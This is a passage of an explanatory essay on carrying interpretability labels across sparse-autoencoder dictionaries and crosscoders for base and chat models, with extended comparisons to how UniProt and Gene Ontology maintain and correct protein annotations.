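No pair with a cosine below 0.7 passed, and neither did any pair that Li matched at random. A cosine above 0.7 therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for passing. Feature splitting explains few of the failures, because replacing a feature with up to eight features from the other dictionary added at most five passes per setting.

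Li also found a cheaper test, which compares what the two features add at the layer the dictionary reads:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the decoder columns, $\rho$ is the activation similarity, and $r$ is the ratio of the second feature's overall activation strength to the first's. A result of at most 0.25 predicts a pass. In the invented example, if the two "days of the week" features are equally strong and have an activation similarity of 0.95, the result is 0.16. For the number feature and its closer partner, both $r$ and $\rho$ are 0.77 and the result is 0.66, so the label should not transfer automatically. On Li's main test images, the rule was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

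Li also wanted to know whether a feature that passed kept its name in the other dictionary, which is the question that matters most to an annotator. But too few features could be named from the objects marked in the image collection to answer it.

Suvorikova and colleagues replace yes-or-no matches with shares of activation energy. They use a method called optimal transport to distribute each feature's energy among the features of the other dictionary with a low total dissimilarity. In two 64-feature dictionaries for a tiny model trained on children's stories, one pair of features responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75% of the first feature's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's energy. A label might therefore describe nearly everything the first feature does but only about half of what the second does. The shares depend on the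 texts and settings, and Suvorikova and colleagues warn that the shares do not establish that two features mean the same thing.

### Larger dictionaries and canonical units

Leask and colleagues argue that making dictionaries larger is unlikely to produce what they call canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that can't be divided further. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would find such a set, in which case labels would have to be moved only once, to the final dictionary.

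They tested completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, which they call stitching. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction, the feature is novel, because it carries information that the smaller dictionary missed. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary probably already had that information, and the new feature should replace the old ones. They could not test every combination, so they used the cosine threshold to sort features into the two groups.

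In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of them was active on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. No matching method could name such a feature using labels from the smaller dictionary.

Features can also combine as a dictionary grows. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine features, a dictionary can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one needs to be active. Training favours the combinations because it rewards having fewer active features. The label "blue" then can't be carried over to any single feature.

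Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in real dictionaries by training a second, smaller dictionary on the 49,152 decoder columns of a GPT-2 dictionary. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder columns. The rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists, so the experiment shows that many features can be partly broken down, but not that they are purely combinations of these parts.

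Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. This is sensible for a single project, but two teams that follow the advice may choose different dictionaries and then be unable to use each other's labels.

### Training for stable features

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that researchers should measure whether independent runs produce the same features and choose training methods that make them do so. Their measure, PW-MCC, pairs the features of two dictionaries and averages the similarity of the pairs. They reached 0.80 on a language model's activations with TopK dictionaries, which keep only the $k$ largest feature activations. They also found that more consistent features had more similar explanations, which is encouraging for carrying labels between dictionaries.

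An average cosine of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of features match. If 75% of pairs had a cosine of 0.97 and the rest had 0.3, the average would be about 0.80, but a quarter of the labels would have no matching feature to transfer to.

Part of the dispute comes from comparing different designs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust to the choice of random seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier reports of more than 90% overlap came from smaller dictionaries with the original recipe, which penalises the total activation. They too found more overlap with that recipe, and less as TopK dictionaries grew. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2:

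| Design | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active features, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. For annotators, raising the share of stable features from 52% to 72% seems worth losing 1.6 points of explained variance. More training helped less, with the share of unstable TopK features levelling off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

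Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Since it starts from known features, a maintainer could perhaps keep many of their labels, but the researchers did not test this. The further training also made some features less likely to reappear. Other groups have tried tying features to typical examples in the data, ordering them by importance, and training on text the model wrote.

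### One index for two models

Fine-tuning a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model also changes its activations. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing abilities and leaves the lower layers largely intact. Many old labels may therefore still apply, but the old dictionary would have no feature for anything new.

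A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, is one dictionary for both models. It reads both models' activations on the same text and produces a single list of feature activations $f_j$. Each feature has a separate decoder column for each model:

$$\tilde h^{base} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \tilde h^{chat} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

One index, and so one label, covers both models. The lengths of the two columns indicate how much each model uses the feature, and researchers combine them into a score:

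$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{chat}\| - \|d_j^{base}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{chat}\|, \|d_j^{base}\|)}\right)$$

A feature whose chat and base columns both have length 1 scores 0.5 and counts as shared. If the chat column has length 1 and the base column has length 0.05, the feature scores 0.975 and counts as "chat-only".

Minder and colleagues showed that many chat-only features are artefacts of training. The original design penalises each use of a feature by $f_j(\|d_j^{base}\| + \|d_j^{chat}\|)$, which produces these artefacts in two ways. If the base model uses a concept only weakly, a nonzero base column may add more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error, so training shrinks the column to zero. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept as a base-only feature and a separate chat-only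 feature. This can happen because two features with one column each incur the same penalty as one feature with both. An annotator would then label the same concept twice and conclude that fine-tuning had replaced one feature with the other.

To detect these errors, the researchers calculated the multiple of a feature's chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations, and divided it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. Calculating the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed the test.

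A different training rule, BatchTopK, mostly removed the problem. It keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of texts and does not penalize the length of a column. Two features for one concept now take up two of the limited places, so training favors a single shared feature. Minder and colleagues checked the result by adding features to the base model's activations and running the rest of the chat model on them. The higher-scoring half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens examined in each answer, compared with 6% for the other half. Some features also had clear meanings. One was active when the user said something false, and another responded much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?"

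Even this crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that is now active on different texts, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. An annotator would need to write a label for the new feature but only correct the label for the old one. Small changes are also easy to miss. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested ten models fine-tuned for narrow behaviours. BatchTopK crosscoders found relevant features for only four or five of them, depending on a setting, while a design that reserves some features for differences between the models found them for all ten.

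A crosscoder can even be trained on unrelated models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes one trained on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B at matching tokens.

### Following features through pretraining

Researchers have also trained crosscoders on checkpoints from pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared pairs and triplets of checkpoints of Pythia, from one billion to 286 billion tokens of training. Early features tended to respond to particular tokens, while later ones responded to grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. Some of these changes continued after the model's test accuracy stopped improving. Many simple or uninterpretable features faded, so a label written for an early checkpoint may not apply to any feature in the finished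 model. Training one crosscoder on checkpoints that were far apart was also harder, and it produced more features that were never active and slightly worse predictions.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies the same idea to the matrix that produces a model's next-token scores. It uses one dictionary for all checkpoints because matching separate dictionaries is error-prone. Each vocabulary token keeps the same feature values throughout training, while each feature has a separate decoder column for each checkpoint. The column's length shows how strongly the feature affects the scores at that checkpoint.

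A crosscoder's labels carry over only between the models it was trained on. If the developer releases another checkpoint, the crosscoder has no decoder column for it. Training a new crosscoder from a different random start would probably renumber the features and lose some of them, which is the problem the first crosscoder was meant to avoid.

### Moving a label or looking at two

Neuronpedia's posts describe no tool that moves labels between dictionaries. The closest is NP-Feature-Compare, a site by Melissa Wessel that Lin and colleagues announced in April 2026. It shows two features chosen by the user side by side and lets the user share a link to the comparison. The example compares a feature of Gemma 3 4B with one from the model's instruction-tuned version. The user has to decide whether the two correspond, and the announcement mentions no way to search for a counterpart or copy a label.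 The site therefore covers only the last step of what tools do when they match functions between two builds of a program, where a person inspects a proposed match.

Paulo and Belrose have published code for matching features, so the matching itself is not the obstacle. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) proposes two checks that a transfer tool could use, although its matches are between layers of one network. In the first, a language model judges whether the paired features are similar. In the second, the software replaces one feature with the other and measures how much the reconstruction and predictions worsen. The researchers ran the language model's evaluation five times because its ratings varied.

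There may be little demand for a transfer tool because a language model can label a new dictionary cheaply, and the new labels at least describe the new features. But relabelling does not recover what people added, such as comments, counterexamples and reports that a label had failed a test. Test sentences are the easiest to keep because they don't depend on a feature's index. The researcher who tried "three loaves" on feature 20,511 could run the same sentence through any later dictionary and see which features are active on it.

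## What genome databases show about decades of annotation

Biological annotations, like test sentences for features, can remain usable after the numbering changes because biologists attach them to sequences, which any laboratory can read again.

A genome is all of an organism's DNA, which biologists write as a long string of four letters. Stretches called genes contain the instructions for making proteins, which are chains of amino acids written with about 20 letters. To annotate a genome, people and programs mark where its genes are and record what the proteins do. Nobody has tested most of the proteins in a laboratory, so the record consists largely of informed guesses. It is much older than feature browsers. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026) traces it to Margaret Dayhoff's *Atlas of Protein Sequence and Structure*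 of 1965. The protein database Swiss-Prot, which grew out of this tradition, followed in July 1986 and is now part of UniProt, which institutes in Europe and the United States run together.

Two laboratories that sequence the same protein get the same letters, apart from mistakes and natural variation. The sequence can therefore serve as an identifier, like the bytes of a function, whereas a feature's index depends on how somebody trained the dictionary. Even so, biologists have not settled the list of human coding genes. *More than 2,500 coding genes in the human reference gene set* reports that the status of this many genes is still unsettled, although two of the catalogues it compares are almost the same size, at 20,444 and 20,484 entries. Reverse engineers have a similar problem when they disagree about where a function ends.

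### Accession numbers and coordinates

UniProt gives each protein entry an accession number, such as P30043 for the human enzyme BLVRB. The number should stay the same when curators learn something new about the protein. Biologists knew that BLVRB helps break down heme, the iron compound in blood, and a recent paper showed that it also attaches a chemical group to other proteins, including the insulin receptor. Curators added the finding to BLVRB's existing entry and to the entries of the proteins it modifies (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *UniProt*).

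If UniProt drops an entry, the sequence stays in UniParc, an archive that also lists the sequence's accession and version numbers in other databases. A reader who finds an old accession number in a paper can therefore still trace the protein, though this takes more work than an ordinary search. UniParc had about 1.05 billion entries in January 2026, of which about 70 million were inactive (UniProt, 2026).

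The AlphaFold Database, a collection of predicted protein structures, gives an idea of how well such identifiers last. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* compare version 6 with version 4, which had 214.7 million proteins. Of those, about 82% were unchanged, 18% had been removed, and only 0.1% remained in changed form. An old reference is therefore far more likely to lead nowhere than to a changed entry. In a retrained dictionary of the same size, every old index still leads to a feature, but usually an unrelated one, and the reader gets no warning.

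Genes also have positions, and these do change. An assembly is a reconstruction of a whole genome from many partial readings, and researchers publish better ones from time to time. If a new assembly fills a gap with 250 extra letters, every gene further along that chromosome shifts by 250, just as functions move when a developer adds code in front of them. To convert the old positions, researchers align the two assemblies and list the matching blocks. A program such as liftOver, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, finds the block that contains a position and applies that block's shift. It can't convert a position in a stretch that the new assembly left out. UniProt's pages name the assembly along with each gene's location, because the location means little without it.

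Conversion moves an annotation without checking that it is still true. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Gene Ontology Consortium reruns its automatic annotation at every release, and that curators review the manual annotations when a gene product's sequence changes a lot. A reverse-engineering team could do the same by flagging each transferred comment on a function whose instructions had changed. That would have flagged the comment "never checks the length" on the new version of `parse_header`.

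### Reviewed and unreviewed entries

In UniProt, expert curators add and evaluate the information in each Swiss-Prot entry, while software annotates the entries in TrEMBL. Swiss-Prot had 576,073 entries on 4 November 2026, according to Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026). TrEMBL had 202,556,314 in January 2026, when Swiss-Prot held about 0.28% of the combined total.

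TrEMBL has probably become much smaller since then. In June 2025 UniProt (2025) announced that it would keep unreviewed proteins only if they came from a selected set of genomes or had valuable extra data, such as an experimental annotation or a 3D structure. Many of the others were near-copies from repeated sequencing of the same species, and they slowed searches and cluttered the results. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder counted 125.9 million entries that last appeared in the main database in 2025. UniProt had marked another 58.8 million for removal, which would leave about 141 million.

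Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder accept that this makes the database easier to use, but object that the removed proteins are now harder to find and come with less annotation. The loss is uneven: UniProt kept only 22.6% of the entries for archaea, a group of single-celled organisms, counting those it had already archived. Many archaea have never been grown in a laboratory and are known only from DNA collected in the environment. A feature browser that hid rarely active features would face the same objection, but UniProt at least moved the sequences to an archive where their old numbers still work.

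Software annotates the unreviewed proteins mostly by grouping similar proteins into families and applying rules that copy experimentally verified annotations from studied members to unstudied ones. In one recent extension, 9,141 new rules produced 119.6 million predictions, or about 13,000 per rule. A wrong rule can therefore produce thousands of wrong annotations, but correcting the rule also corrects them. ProtNLM, a language model from Google that reads amino-acid sequences, has named more than 28 million proteins that UniProt had listed as uncharacterised. *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* notes that a user can trace each piece of information in an entry to a publication, a transfer rule or an algorithm.

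Expert review is slow because somebody has to read the papers. Between late January and early November 2026, Swiss-Prot grew by 1,446 entries. At that pace, curators would need more than 70,000 years to review what remains in TrEMBL, even if no new sequences arrived. The November release added 332 sequences and revised the annotations of 506,048 existing entries, or 88% of the database. Most of these revisions must have been automatic, since nobody could reread half a million entries between releases. But they suggest that a catalogue of this kind takes a good deal of work to maintain even when it hardly grows.

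### A shared vocabulary and its evidence codes

Gene Ontology gives biologists a common vocabulary for what genes do. Each term has an identifier, a definition and links to other terms. For example, "DNA-binding transcription factor activity" is GO:0003700, a subtype of "transcription regulator activity". The terms cover what a molecule does, where in the cell it acts, and which larger process it contributes to. An annotation links one gene product to one term, so a full description usually takes several annotations.

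Programs can count and compare such terms more easily than free text, which helps biologists interpret experiments. If 200 genes become more active in diseased tissue, software can test whether terms such as "inflammation" occur among them more often than chance would predict. An interpretability researcher who finds 200 features that became more active after fine-tuning has only 200 free-text phrases to read.

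But the vocabulary needs constant repair. It had 39,906 terms in July 2025, and over about three years its editors had added 768 and retired 4,173. Many of the retired terms were redundant, too specific or inconsistently used. Since 2022 the editors have marked old terms as obsolete and pointed to a replacement where one exists, instead of merging terms. Curators still have to move the annotations. Retiring one group of terms for proteins that bind to histones, which package DNA, meant reviewing over 2,000 annotations by hand. Aleksander and colleagues ask researchers to cite the release they used, because a later one may give different results.

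Each annotation has an evidence code and a reference to its source. One code is IDA, which stands for "inferred from direct assay" and has nothing to do with the disassembler IDA Pro. The table compares some common codes with the ways in which researchers support labels on features:

| Code | Inferred from | What supports the annotation | Nearest equivalent for a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDA | Direct assay | Somebody measured the activity itself | None as direct, because a feature's effect depends on the rest of the network |
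| IMP | Mutant phenotype | Somebody altered the gene and saw what changed in the organism | Removing or amplifying the feature and comparing outputs |
| IEP | Expression pattern | The gene is active at a relevant time or place | Reading the texts on which the feature is most active |
| ISS | Sequence or structural similarity | The protein resembles one with a known function | Copying the label of a matching feature in another dictionary |
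| IEA | Electronic annotation | A program assigned the term and nobody reviewed the result | A language model's label that nobody has checked |

*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* warns that expression patterns and mutant phenotypes can suggest a function but often don't settle it. Nearly all labels on neural network features rest on the equivalent of an expression pattern. The article also warns against treating every experimental evidence code as better than every computational one. Experiments that test many genes at once often produce annotations that no curator has reviewed individually, while experts review each annotation they infer from a protein's evolutionary history. The code therefore indicates the type of evidence but not its quality.

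Users can still filter annotations by evidence code. *ScGOclust*, a tool that compares cell types between species, offers a standard set without electronic annotations and a stringent set that also leaves out most computational ones. If the names in a Ghidra database had similar codes, a team could filter for the tested names instead of guessing which they were. Choosing a code from a short list also takes less time than writing a comment.

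Gene Ontology also combines annotations into pathway models, which come closer to an attribution graph. Each model links the activities of several gene products by cause and effect, with evidence for each part. Curators had built 1,571 by July 2025. Because the models share identifiers and terms, the fission yeast database PomBase could join its models into one. Joining them revealed steps whose protein was unknown, and nonessential genes in apparently essential pathways. Researchers can't easily join attribution graphs, because each supernode belongs to only one graph.

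### How wrong functions spread

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked annotations for 37 families of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Biologists had already studied these families in detail. The researchers collected 7,255 sequences that four databases had assigned to them and put each through four checks:

1. Does the sequence match the pattern of the superfamily, the larger group of related families?
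2. Does it match the pattern of its own family?
3. Does it contain the amino acids that the reaction needs?
4. Does it resemble the family closely enough to pass a cutoff set for that family?

A sequence that failed any check counted as misannotated. In Swiss-Prot, error rates were close to zero for most families. In the other three databases, which rely mainly on automatic methods, error rates averaged between 5% and 63% depending on the superfamily. In one of these, GenBank's NR, the share of wrong annotations among submitted sequences rose from almost none in 1993 to about 40% in 2005.

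About 85% of the errors in NR were overpredictions, where the annotation was more specific than the evidence allowed. Typically, a protein clearly belongs to a superfamily but is annotated with one particular reaction. A reverse engineer makes the same mistake by naming a function `aes_decrypt` when the code shows only that it is a cipher.

The three automatic databases usually had similar error rates, partly because they contained many identical sequences with identical annotations. Finding the same annotation in all three was therefore weak evidence that it was correct. When the researchers rechecked 111 misannotated sequences, 96% still had the same annotations. One soybean protein was labeled as the enzyme glyoxalase I, although laboratory work had identified it as a different enzyme. Swiss-Prot had the same wrong name. Publishing the correct identification did not fix the entries, because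 someone still had to update them.

The checks seem reliable, since the protocol had correctly classified 26 of the 27 sequences that laboratories later characterised. But Schnoes and colleagues chose enzymes because their functions have unusually precise definitions, and 37 families can't represent all proteins.

Errors spread because software often names a new protein after its closest relative in the database, which may itself have been named the same way. If each copy has a 90% chance of being right, the chance after four copies in a row is about 66%, yet the last entry looks as reliable as the first. A mistake in a heavily used source also spreads to many other entries at once. According to *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024*, many new plant genomes get their annotations by similarity to Arabidopsis, a small weed that plant biologists study. Analysts run the same risk when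 they use matching tools to transfer names from version 1 of a binary to version 2, and then from version 2 to version 3.

Notation for uncertainty can also cause errors when software misreads it. Enzymes have four-part numbers, and curators leave the last part blank if they know the type of reaction but not the exact one. *ENZYMAP* summarises a study of KEGG, a database of chemical pathways, which found that software had matched these incomplete numbers to particular reactions. As a result, it had given 58 of 135 *E. coli* genes with incomplete numbers a wrong reaction.

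In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) started with 1,058 sequences that the enzyme database BRENDA assigned to one reaction. They had 122 of the genes made and tested the 65 that produced soluble protein. Of the 24 proteins with the typical structure for this reaction, 14 worked as expected. The other 41 did not have that structure, and some of them catalysed other reactions. They inferred that at least 78% of the sequences in the class were misannotated. This estimate relies on structure as well as the tests, since they tested only a small share of the sequences and some inactive proteins may have folded incorrectly. Across all of BRENDA, nearly 18% of sequences did not resemble any experimentally tested member of their class.

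Review does not catch every error. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* points out that mistakes in the underlying science are much harder to find than faulty predictions. It gives the example of the enzyme lysozyme, whose chemical mechanism biologists thought they knew for decades until new work contradicted it in 2001. Before then, a curator could have copied the old mechanism accurately from a respectable paper and still recorded an error.

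### Volunteers, contests and the best-known genes

UniProt asks researchers to report papers that its entries have missed. Researchers fill in a simple form, a curator reviews the submission, and the entry credits the contributor by ORCID, a personal identifier for researchers. By 2024 UniProt had received 3,967 submissions, which updated the entries for 3,504 proteins using 1,744 papers. For comparison, Gene Ontology's curators extracted annotations from roughly 15,000 papers in about three years. The submissions are useful, but volunteers send far too few to replace paid curators, who still have to review each one.

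Researchers probably contribute little because the work benefits other people more than themselves. UniProt now plans to find relevant papers automatically and ask their authors to check and extend the results, and it is exploring drafts written by language models. Correcting a draft takes less effort than filling in a form, and a paper's authors know its subject. Neuronpedia's players wrote thousands of labels when there was a leaderboard, but neither they nor anyone else was an expert on the neurons.

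Contests have attracted more people, with mixed results. UniProt asked machine-learning researchers to predict which proteins bind metals, but every entry included many false positives. It also supplied curated data for CAFA, a contest to predict protein function, and Bateman and colleagues reported a good success rate. A year later, Aleksander and colleagues wrote that predictions from the latest CAFA contest were still too imprecise for Gene Ontology to include. In an earlier trial, language models wrote plausible but subtly wrong definitions for new terms, and only the more expert curators noticed the errors, so a vote among casual readers would probably have approved them.

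Research attention is also uneven. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* measured how much experimental knowledge had accumulated about each human protein by each December from 2013 to 2022, and found "consistently high biases". In Swiss-Prot, 20 of the 14,947 species account for 21% of the entries. This unevenness matters when software copies annotations from one protein to another. In the enzyme class that Rembeza and Engqvist studied, more than 90% of the sequences came from bacteria, but 14 of the 17 characterised ones came from organisms with more complex cells, such as plants and animals, so the software often inferred function from distant relatives.

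Interpretability researchers may be heading the same way, because all three teams that group features in attribution graphs relied on the capitals questions. Automatic labels give every feature some text, but they don't lead people to study the difficult ones.

### Where the comparison with networks holds

Neuronpedia's launch post compared interpretability with genome research, and Lindsey and colleagues titled their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The comparison works best for how annotations are organised. Genomes and neural networks both have far more parts than people can review, so both need automatic annotations, a smaller reviewed set, and clear labels to distinguish the two.

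Overprediction is also a shared problem, as with the feature that seemed to be only about nuclear weapons. Electronic annotations in Gene Ontology tend to use broader terms, which lowers the risk, but a feature label can be too broad, as "snippets of code" was for a model trained only on code. A vocabulary of related broader and narrower terms would let an annotator choose the level of detail the evidence supports. Interpretability researchers would first have to agree on what kinds of thing a feature can do, and biologists have been revising their list for many years.

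Copying labels by similarity has a weaker basis in neural networks than in proteins. Proteins with similar sequences usually share an ancestor, which is a reason to expect similar functions, although the error rates show how often this expectation fails. Two dictionaries trained from different random starts share no ancestor, even if they describe the same network. A chat model descends from its base model, so copying labels between them is closer to what biologists do, but a researcher should still mark each copied label as such and link it to the original.

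Experiments are much easier on neural networks than on proteins. Rembeza and Engqvist lost 57 of their 122 proteins before they could test them, while an agent can test a feature on thousands of texts in an afternoon. A reviewed set of features could therefore grow much faster than Swiss-Prot has. But tests of a feature give less definite answers than chemists can give about which reaction an enzyme catalyses.

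The biggest difference is how long the thing being annotated lasts. Human proteins hardly change in the time it takes to study them, so a correction a curator made in 1990 may still be saving people work. A laboratory can replace a language model within months, and the players' labels for GPT-2 neurons lost most of their use within about a year. Curating a network on Swiss-Prot's scale would be justified only if the network stayed in use for many years, or if its successors shared enough of its features for the old entries to apply to them.
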